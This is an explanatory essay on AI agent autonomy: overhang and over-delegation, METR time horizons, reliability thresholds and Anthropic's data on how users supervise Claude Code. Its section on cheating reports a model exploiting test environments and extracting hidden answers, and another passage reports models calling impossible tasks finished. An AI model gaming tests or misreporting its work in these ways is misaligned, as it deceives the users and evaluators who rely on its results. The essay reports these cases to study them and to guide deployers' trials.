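# When AI agents can do more than they are allowed to, and when they are allowed more than they can do reliably

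## Capability, permission and the two gaps between them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The tools let it run code, edit files, search the web or send messages. The amount of work an agent can do well seldom matches the amount people let it do on its own. When an agent could do more than it does, some researchers and AI companies call the unused ability an "overhang", which better tools, growing trust or competition might bring into use, possibly all at once. When people let an agent do more than it can do reliably, its mistakes take effect before anyone has checked them. A single product can have both problems.

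### A coding agent that has to ask

One example is Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and applies the permission settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the default settings in early 2026 required the user to approve each action by hand. Yet METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a success rate of 50%. This figure is a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate.

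Suppose a developer gives this agent half a day's work, such as moving a program from an old software library to a newer one. The agent has roughly an even chance of finishing the job alone, but it has to wait for the developer to approve every command with a click. If the job takes 150 commands and each approval takes ten seconds, the developer spends 25 minutes on approvals and cannot leave the desk, because they are spread over the whole run.

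Describing this situation takes four terms. *Reliable capability* is the work an agent completes unaided at the success rate that the stakes of the task require. Whether the half-day job falls within it depends on the consequences of failure. A 50% chance of success may be enough if the agent works on a copy of the code and the developer can throw a bad attempt away, but almost certainly not if the result goes straight to customers.

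*Authorised autonomy* is what the deployer or user means to let the agent do without asking, which under the default settings is nothing. *Effective permission* is what the agent's settings, credentials and network access actually let it do. The two can easily differ. A developer may want the agent to access only one folder, yet start it from an account that also holds the password to the customer database. If the agent uses that password to open the database, it takes an *out-of-scope action*, one outside what the user or deployer authorised.

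The fourth term, *exercised autonomy*, is how far the agent acts without human involvement in real use. Users can raise it openly by switching on *auto-approval*, a setting that lets actions go ahead without a person approving each one. They can also raise it without changing a setting, through *approval fatigue*, the decline in a person's attention as permission prompts accumulate. A user who has clicked "yes" 140 times has formally approved every action, but probably didn't read the last ten prompts with much care.

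None of the last three follows from capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision: a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each step, or let a weaker one run alone on simple tasks. Anthropic describes autonomy as emerging in a deployment from the model, the user and the product together. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Feng, McDonald and Zhang are describing the autonomy that someone designs, while Anthropic is describing the autonomy that results.

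### Overhang and over-delegation

From here on, *overhang* means reliable capability that goes unused. *Over-delegation* is effective permission that exceeds the agent's reliable capability. *Release* is the gradual or sudden shift of unused capability into use.

The two definitions deliberately use different comparisons. Overhang compares what an agent can do with what it actually does, while over-delegation compares what it can do reliably with what its permissions allow. An agent that holds a database password it has never used is already over-delegated, because a single use could cause harm. Overhang is measured against actual use because an ability brings no benefit until someone uses it.

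Both faults are much older than AI agents. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use automation such as alarms and automatic landing systems. They called neglect or underuse of automation "disuse", overreliance on it "misuse", and its introduction by designers and managers without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it "abuse". Overhang corresponds fairly well to disuse. Over-delegation often looks more like abuse, although it is usually matched with misuse, because the person who leaves the password in the account may be an administrator who never interacts with the agent.

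Their explanation of disuse also applies to permission prompts. They found that people commonly stop heeding an alarm because it goes off falsely, and that this often happens because nobody considered how rare the real danger was when setting the alarm's sensitivity. A prompt before every command has the same weakness. If one command in 500 is harmful, 499 out of 500 prompts are false alarms, and a user who learns to ignore them is both neglecting the safeguard and relying too much on the agent.

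*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, plots people's trust in automation against its capability. On the diagonal, trust matches capability, and Lee and See call it calibrated. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. In one case of misuse, pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. In another, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

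Trust and permission are different. Lee and See define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with intentions and practical constraints in between. An operator can trust a machine and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on. A trusting disposition doesn't necessarily make people careless either. In one experiment that Lee and See report, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. A generous permission setting therefore doesn't prove that nobody is watching.

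### Why the gap is not one number

The size of the gap for a given agent is defined only for a specific task and a required success rate. The percentages below are made-up examples for the coding agent described above.

| Task | Chance of success alone | Chance the stakes require | What the settings do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a failing test on a copy of the code | 95% | 80% | Ask before each command | Overhang |
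| Move to the new library, on a copy | 50% | 40% | Ask before each command | Overhang |
| Move to the new library, straight to customers | 50% | 95% | Ask before each command | Neither: the limit fits the task |
| Run a script that alters the live database | 90% | 99.9% | Let it run, because the script is on an old list of approved commands | Over-delegation |

The deployer has given the agent too much permission on the database script, even though the agent is far better at running the script than at moving the library. The library job appears twice, with the same agent and the same odds of success. Whether the prompts waste the developer's time or protect the customers depends only on how much harm a failure would do. An average over the four rows would hide these differences.

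Lee and See describe trust as having high "functional specificity" when it follows the capability of each function of a machine, and high "temporal specificity" when it follows changes in that capability from moment to moment. A single auto-approval switch for the whole agent has neither, so it holds back the test repairs when it is off and lets the library change go out to customers unchecked when it is on.

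Measures of capability and autonomy can also differ in their units. Anthropic cites METR's figure of nearly five hours alongside its own finding that even very long uninterrupted runs of Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. The five hours are the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes are the time the agent ran. An agent might do five hours of human work in 20 minutes, so subtracting one figure from the other gives nothing meaningful. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly write a "capability–control gap" as the capability of AI systems minus society's capacity to control them, but concede that neither has an agreed measure. Their formula is shorthand for a comparison, and "the gap" between an agent's capability and its autonomy is best read the same way.

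### Why capability goes unused

Some abilities go unused because nobody has tried them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that neither the company nor its partners knew everything the model could do, and that he expected people to discover its cleverer uses together over months and years. Individual users also overlook what a system can do for them. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists, among the causes of disuse, failing to recognise that an automated option is available and misjudging how useful it is. Untried abilities fit the definition of overhang awkwardly and are at most suspected overhang, because nobody can call an ability reliable before testing it.

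Other abilities go unused because someone deliberately withholds permission or access. Examples are Claude Code's approval prompts and an employer's refusal to give an agent the company's payment credentials. Withholding produces overhang only when it is a mistake, as with the test repairs in the table. It can also be the right decision, as with the library change that goes straight to customers.

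The effort of using automation accounts for the rest. Lee and See note that people leave automation off when the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. With agents, that effort includes connecting them to old software, learning what to ask for and, above all, checking the results. Code is fairly easy to test, but Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a good deal of effort. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much "thinking power" as the typical user. That difference could arise because the effort holds most people back or because most people have less need of the product, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the first explanation. A separate OpenAI report adds that access leads to results only where people have both the ability and the incentive to use AI in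 real work.

Of these obstacles, only deliberate withholding can disappear overnight. The developer in the example can turn on auto-approval with one setting, and a vendor can change the default for every customer in a single update. Discovery is slower overall, because although one person's trick can spread within days, Clark was describing years of such tricks. Friction mostly declines slowly because it has many sources. A price cut can remove one of them in a day, but the integration work and the checking remain.

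Several obstacles can also limit an agent at the same time, so removing one may add little autonomy. If a company drops its approval rule before anyone has connected the agent to anything useful, the agent will gain little autonomy at first. But its effective permission expands immediately for every task the rule covered, including those it does badly. A sudden loosening can therefore create over-delegation at once, while the overhang shrinks only gradually.

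### Where the word "overhang" comes from

The term entered AI debate as "hardware overhang", which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software for them. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a talk given with Carl Shulman on why this might matter for an "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence that follows the first human-level AI. They argued that if hardware is the bottleneck, the first such AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. Little capacity will remain for extra copies, and later growth will keep to the pace at which hardware improves. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will go on improving long after it is good enough, so once someone develops the missing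 software, people can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. Growth should therefore be more gradual after an early breakthrough than after a late one.

The meaning of the word then shifted. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on a forum about AI risk, reports that the writer's friends gave different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" meant, and it recommends defining the term whenever it is used or else avoiding it. By 2023 Clark was writing of GPT-4's "capability overhang", meaning abilities in a released model that nobody had yet found. In January 2026 OpenAI used that phrase for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Fortune (2026) reported later that month that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had heard the idea repeatedly at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Clark had used the term partly as a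 warning, since undiscovered abilities include undiscovered misuses, whereas OpenAI used it chiefly to describe a missed opportunity.

The term "deployment overhang" dates from a February 2026 Anthropic study, co-written by Clark, which used it for the case in which models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It is the closest of these terms to overhang as defined above, but the older argument for a sudden jump does not automatically apply to it. Sandberg and Shulman could expect a jump because spare computers can run new software as soon as it exists. Some spare autonomy can be released by changing a setting, but some requires years of integration and checking. The amount of spare autonomy is also uncertain. METR's five-hour figure is for a 50% success rate, and few employers would hand over half a day's unsupervised work at those odds. At the success rate that most jobs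 require, there would be less unused autonomy, perhaps much less.

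## Estimating how much autonomy an agent can handle reliably

METR's five-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time on METR's own tasks. A deployer needs to know how long a task the agent can complete often enough on the deployer's own work. Estimating that from METR's figure requires adjusting for differences in the required success rate, the scoring rules and the tasks, and any of these can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

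### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks with a clear pass or fail. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. Where METR has no reliable human time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

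Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two counts the same as going from one hour to two. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a post on its modelling assumptions. In a slightly simpler but equivalent form, the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t* is:

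p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β is the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for length gives the longest task that meets any required success rate:

T(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, and β determines how far the horizon shrinks.

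An agent can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent does the same jobs repeatedly, its deployer can use a trial to find out which ones it always gets right.

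METR's human testers also start each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers rather than to people who already know the project. A task that takes one hour for a developer experienced with the project may therefore be much longer on METR's scale.

### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or longer. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the specific number literally, partly because the human completion times for many of the long tasks are guesses. In May METR warned that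 its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the main results are that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is presumably for 50% success, METR's usual headline rate.

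The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. A deployer should therefore be wary of applying a time horizon measured on coding tasks to work such as choosing a research direction.

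The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, enough to turn a 40-hour horizon into 17 or 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so not all the known errors make the models look more capable than they are.

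### How the required success rate changes the gap

Claude Opus 4.6 is a good worked example because METR has examined its curve closely. In February 2026, METR estimated its horizons at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting and revised them to 11 hours 59 minutes and about 70 minutes. The revised horizons determine the curve, with β at about 0.6, and the formula gives the task length for any other success rate.

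Suppose a deployer lets this agent work alone on tasks of up to 30 minutes, and the agent does exactly that. Its permitted and actual autonomy are then the same, so a single comparison with the autonomy it can handle reliably is enough to reveal either overhang or over-delegation.

| Success rate the stakes require | Longest task on the curve | What the 30-minute limit amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | Large overhang |
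| 80% | 70 minutes | Some overhang |
| 90% | 18 minutes | Over-delegation |
| 95% | 5 minutes | Over-delegation |
| 99% | 19 seconds | Over-delegation |

Every row has the same agent and settings. At 50% the deployer is using a small fraction of what the agent can do, and at 95% the limit is six times too high.

The bottom rows are extrapolations, and nobody has tested the curve that far out. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on small choices of method. For example, the February pair of horizons gives 3 minutes at 95% and 9 seconds at 99%, and the March correction doubled the 99% figure with only a modest repair to the fitting.

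The curve also fits easy tasks poorly. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower everywhere. To see the effect, METR refitted Opus 4.6's curve as though the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. With horizons of 9 and 2 hours, the formula gives about 22 minutes at 95% and nearly 4 minutes at 99%, compared with 19 seconds at 99% under the original fit. Failures on the easiest tasks account for most of that difference.

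In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how the time a task takes a person relates to its difficulty for an AI, a relationship METR assumes is steady. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes three. The 5-minute horizon at 95% lies within that range. If Fithian is right, a deployer who divides half-hour jobs into five-minute ones should not expect much extra reliability from the shorter length alone.

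For jobs that need very high reliability, an agent may have no time horizon. One of METR's alternative models caps success at 99.5% even on trivial tasks, so under that model no task is short enough to reach the 99.9% required for the live-database script in the earlier example. METR chose the cap with human error in mind, citing research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. An employer who needs 99.9% reliability has to rely on backups and second checks, whether a person or an agent does the work.

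### When the agent cheats on the test

The estimates so far assume that an agent that passes a task did so without cheating. This assumption mattered a great deal in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same basic harness. In one case, the model packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

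METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but this left no data for several of the informative long tasks, and the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust.

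The strict figure is the most useful one for a deployer, because an employer who asks for a working program gets nothing from an agent that only satisfies the tests. It may still understate what the model could do without cheating, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. METR notes that the wording of the prompt and the task can change how often a model cheats, so the rate in a given company's harness could be higher or lower.

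### From benchmarks to real work

Most agent benchmarks are more like METR's tasks than like an ordinary job. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 43 benchmarks to US occupations and found the tasks heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of employment. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. Employers in those fields therefore have little published evidence to start from.

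Results on real work look quite different, even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November report, covers the company's own use of coding agents. Like METR, it relates success to the time a person would need, but it uses tasks that OpenAI's researchers had delegated during their work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that success varied by task, with agents succeeding on 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a model once it is trained.

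Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced that the company now had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be accurate, because the September claim is about which tasks an agent can do, while the November figure is about how often it completes the tasks it is given.

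In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the new data to argue against forecasts based on METR's chart. He compared OpenAI's internal horizon with the METR horizon expected from the same model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At 80% success, the expected horizon was 33 times the internal one. For Google, which has released similar data, the ratio was 41. A second comparison used a reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

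Naam responds to three objections in an addendum, including that the ECI may be the wrong measure. The benchmark side of the comparison is converted from index scores, so any error in the conversion directly affects the ratio. The move from 33 to 133 shows how much the choice of comparison matters.

Another objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, is hard to believe. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 amounts to a lead of about 18 months, yet OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are the top two models on the ECI. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule out such a lead, however, because the company has not published comparable data, as Naam complains.

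The objection about impossible tasks is harder to dismiss, because METR's tasks all have solutions, whereas a researcher may ask an agent for something that cannot be done, or not with the data and tools it has. Suppose 10% of delegated tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To reach 80% overall, the agent must then succeed on 89% of the possible ones, which on Opus 4.6's curve cuts the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to 22. If 17.5% are impossible, it must succeed on 97% of the rest, and the horizon falls to about two minutes, a 33-fold drop from 70, although the agent's ability hasn't changed. If 20% are impossible, it would have to succeed on all the rest, so no 80% horizon exists. OpenAI's agents will have a different curve, but on any curve this shallow the horizon would shrink much as it does here.

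Dividing a published horizon by 33 would therefore be a mistake. The choice of tasks can also distort the internal figures. Researchers may delegate mainly tasks they expect an agent to complete, which would make it look more capable than it is, or they may give it harder tasks of the same length as it improves, which would hide its progress. Still, other evidence supports Naam's main point that benchmark horizons overstate reliability on messy work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR scored their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

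### Getting it right every time

A success rate averaged over many tasks also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and related versions. Much of that drop is expected, since four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being correct are all correct only 89% of the time. The questions are short prompts, not agent tasks, but an agent's work combines many small steps of this kind. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a concern for agents that work by looking at a screen.

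Two models with similar scores can also differ greatly in how consistently they solve problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol were too close to show with confidence which model was better. On a set of 25 solvable problems, Astra solved all 25 in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three. A deployer who ran each model once could easily have concluded that either was suitable.

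### A trial on the deployer's own tasks

Published horizons are useful for deciding which agents to try, but the trial has to use the deployer's own work. The success rate an agent needs depends on the stakes. If checking the agent's work costs *c* and an uncaught failure costs *L*, skipping the check saves money only when the expected loss, (1 − p) × L, is less than *c*. The agent's success rate, *p*, must therefore be above 1 − c/L. If reviewing a test repair costs $10 and a bad one wastes $50 of someone's time, the threshold is 80%. If reviewing the move to a new software library costs $100 and a faulty version costs $2,000 once customers have it, the threshold is 95%. The formula assumes that a review catches every fault. Real reviews miss some, so they are worth less and the required success rate is slightly lower.

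The tasks should be a random sample of recent work. People who pick examples by hand tend to choose clear ones and leave out the vague or impossible requests, where benchmarks differ most from real work. Scoring each kind of work separately also makes sense, because OpenAI's 46% would have been a bad guide to both the training-run checks and the inference code.

The required success rate then determines how many tasks the trial needs. If an agent completes 14 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, the deployer can be 95% confident that its success rate on such work is above 80%. Showing a rate above 95% with the same confidence takes 59 consecutive successes, and showing one above 99% takes 299. Few companies will run 299 trials, so a claim of 99% reliability from a short pilot deserves suspicion. Repeating ten tasks 30 times each can't replace testing 300 different ones, because an agent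 that succeeds on those ten may still fail every time on another. Repeats are still useful for jobs that will recur, because three or four runs often show that an agent succeeds only some of the time.

Finally, the deployer should record what each failure did. An agent that stops and explains that it could not finish has wasted some time, but reporting a broken result as finished may do much more harm. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* found models doing this even with problems they had recognised as unsolvable. The trial should therefore include impossible tasks, and an agent should pass them if it says the job cannot be done. A run also counts as a damaging failure if the agent cheated to pass a test or reached a correct result by taking an out-of-scope action. Only damaging failures then count against the success rate that the stakes require. An agent that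 completes 80% of its jobs and says it could not finish the other 20% could therefore be safe to leave alone on work where an agent that completes 97% but reports every job as done is not.

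## Measuring how much autonomy agents are given and use

Deployers can estimate what an agent does reliably by testing it on their own tasks. They also have to measure the agent's autonomy, and there is no standard method for doing so. The fullest public attempt is Anthropic's February 2026 study, which argued that a "deployment overhang" exists. Its measurements are worth copying, but they are weaker evidence for the overhang than the study's wording suggests.

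### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic used data from two sources. It can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but Claude Code is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. The public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own software, has thousands of customers, but Anthropic sees only their separate tool calls, single actions such as running a command or sending an email, and cannot reliably link them into sessions. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting it by hand.

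A turn in Claude Code lasts from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed over the period. Anthropic focused more on the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. That length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from the middle of that month.

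Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

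Some of the rise in auto-approval may come from differences in who keeps using the product. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to turn on auto-approval from the start.

Anthropic also studied how its own staff used Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

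Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API and found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. On complex work, a human appeared to be involved in 67% of calls, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

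In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests with no real consequences.

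The 0.8% figure is less reassuring for a whole job than for a single call. If every call had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls in a job would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. These actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as writing to customers, so a deployer needs to count the irreversible actions its own agents take.

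### How the study arrives at an overhang

Anthropic reasons that if better models were the only cause of longer turns, the 99.9th percentile of turn length should have jumped with each model release. It rose smoothly instead, which suggests that users were gradually giving existing models more autonomy, and that those models could already handle more than users had been allowing. The results from Anthropic's staff support this, since people intervened less and the work went better. Anthropic also cites, cautiously, the contrast between its 42-minute turns and METR's five-hour time horizon.

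Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in finding that customers could safely use it more. The study also covers only Anthropic's models. These facts don't make the argument wrong, but they are reasons to check each step.

A steady rise in turn length is only weak evidence against improved capability being the main cause. People switch to a new model over days or weeks and take longer to learn what it can do, so a sudden gain in capability can produce a gradual change in use. The published curve is also a seven-day average, which smooths out sharp changes. A better model may also finish existing jobs faster, which would shorten turns while users begin to give it longer jobs.

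Later data look less smooth. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from the software company's clients. It put the 99.9th percentile of turn length at around 70 to 100 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7, the figure climbed above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 by late April 2026. Jellyfish thinks users explore each new model's limits until they reach a stable range. The newsletter Latent Space interprets Anthropic's own chart as showing a recovery from its January dip when Opus 4.6 came out. New models seem to affect the length of the longest turns, although how quickly depends on trust and experimentation.

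The 99.9th percentile of turn length can change even if nobody changes their behaviour, because the mix of users can change. Suppose experienced users make half of all turns, and one in 500 of theirs lasts more than 45 minutes, while newcomers never leave the agent running that long. Then one turn in 1,000 overall exceeds 45 minutes, and the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If more newcomers arrive and experienced users' share of turns falls to a quarter, only one turn in 2,000 is that long, so the percentile falls below 45 minutes.

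Something like this may have happened in early 2026. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, which Anthropic offers as one possible reason for the decline. The autumn rise is harder to explain this way, because an influx of new users should have lowered the tail. A growing share of turns from a small group of heavy users could have raised it, but separating the two effects would take data that track the same users over time.

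Anthropic also suggests that users worked on hobby projects over the holidays and then returned to more tightly defined jobs. If so, some of the longest turns came when mistakes mattered least. A 45-minute run on a hobby project may show that the project's owner could tolerate a 50% success rate, but it is poor evidence that an employer could allow the same run on a live system.

To compare 42 minutes with five hours, we have to convert the agent's running time to human working time. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives a rough idea of the possible range of this conversion, based on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR staff generated in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work without AI, and METR divided that estimate by the time the staff had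 spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to about 13, depending on the person.

METR measured people's time, not the agent's. If the same ratios applied to the agent's running time, a 42-minute turn would represent between one and nine hours of human work. The five-hour horizon is within that range, so the longest turns could already have been using anywhere from about a fifth to all of the model's capability at a 50% success rate. METR regards its ratios as soft upper bounds on the real productivity gain, partly because the judge tended to overestimate human times.

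Running time also includes waiting. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 developers' use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Tool calls longer than a minute were 4% of all tool calls but took 85% of the total tool-call time. One agent in Jellyfish's data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Turn length can also understate how much work is done, because several agents may work at once. The METR employee with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents on average.

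Turns can also be short because the tasks are short, not because anyone held the agent back. In the data that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median request took only two tool calls. An agent that answers a question about a program in 45 seconds has finished the job. Its remaining capability goes unused for lack of longer tasks, so wider permissions or new approval settings would not lead it to do more.

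The evidence from Anthropic's staff avoids the problem of units and includes a measure of success. It shows interventions falling and success rising, but it doesn't measure the gap between the models' ability and the autonomy staff gave them. Both trends would appear without any overhang if the models improved between August and December and staff gave them more autonomy at the same rate. The starting success rate also matters, because an agent whose rate doubled from 20% to 40% would still need close supervision on hard tasks, while one whose rate doubled from 45% to 90% might not.

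A direct test would be to randomly assign similar jobs to two groups, one with an approval prompt for every action and one without, and compare the results. If the jobs went equally well without prompts, the difference in autonomy would be an overhang for that kind of work. Even without such a test, some overhang in Claude Code is plausible, because the default settings made users approve trivial actions by hand. Its size is unknown and can't be estimated from the contrast between 42 minutes and five hours.

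### What other records of coding agents add

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of these measurements on sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Between January and September 2026, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The pattern of very short turns with a few very long ones therefore also appears outside Anthropic's data. However, the sample is unusual because it consists of early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own code.

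The two studies disagree about whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and took this as a sign that the agent limits its own autonomy when unsure. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Different definitions may explain part of this disagreement. Baumann and colleagues give the agent's question tool as their example of a stop, whereas Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping also includes gathering test results and requesting missing passwords. Until someone applies one definition to both datasets, deployers shouldn't rely on the agent to ask when a task is beyond its ability.

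Interruptions are also only a small part of supervision. In the SWE-chat data, once the agent had finished its turn, users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure for about 46% of prompts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study with developers, describes oversight before, during and after an agent's run. A developer who agrees on a detailed plan with the agent and then reads every line it wrote may never interrupt it, and would then look no more careful on Anthropic's measure than one who left the agent unsupervised.

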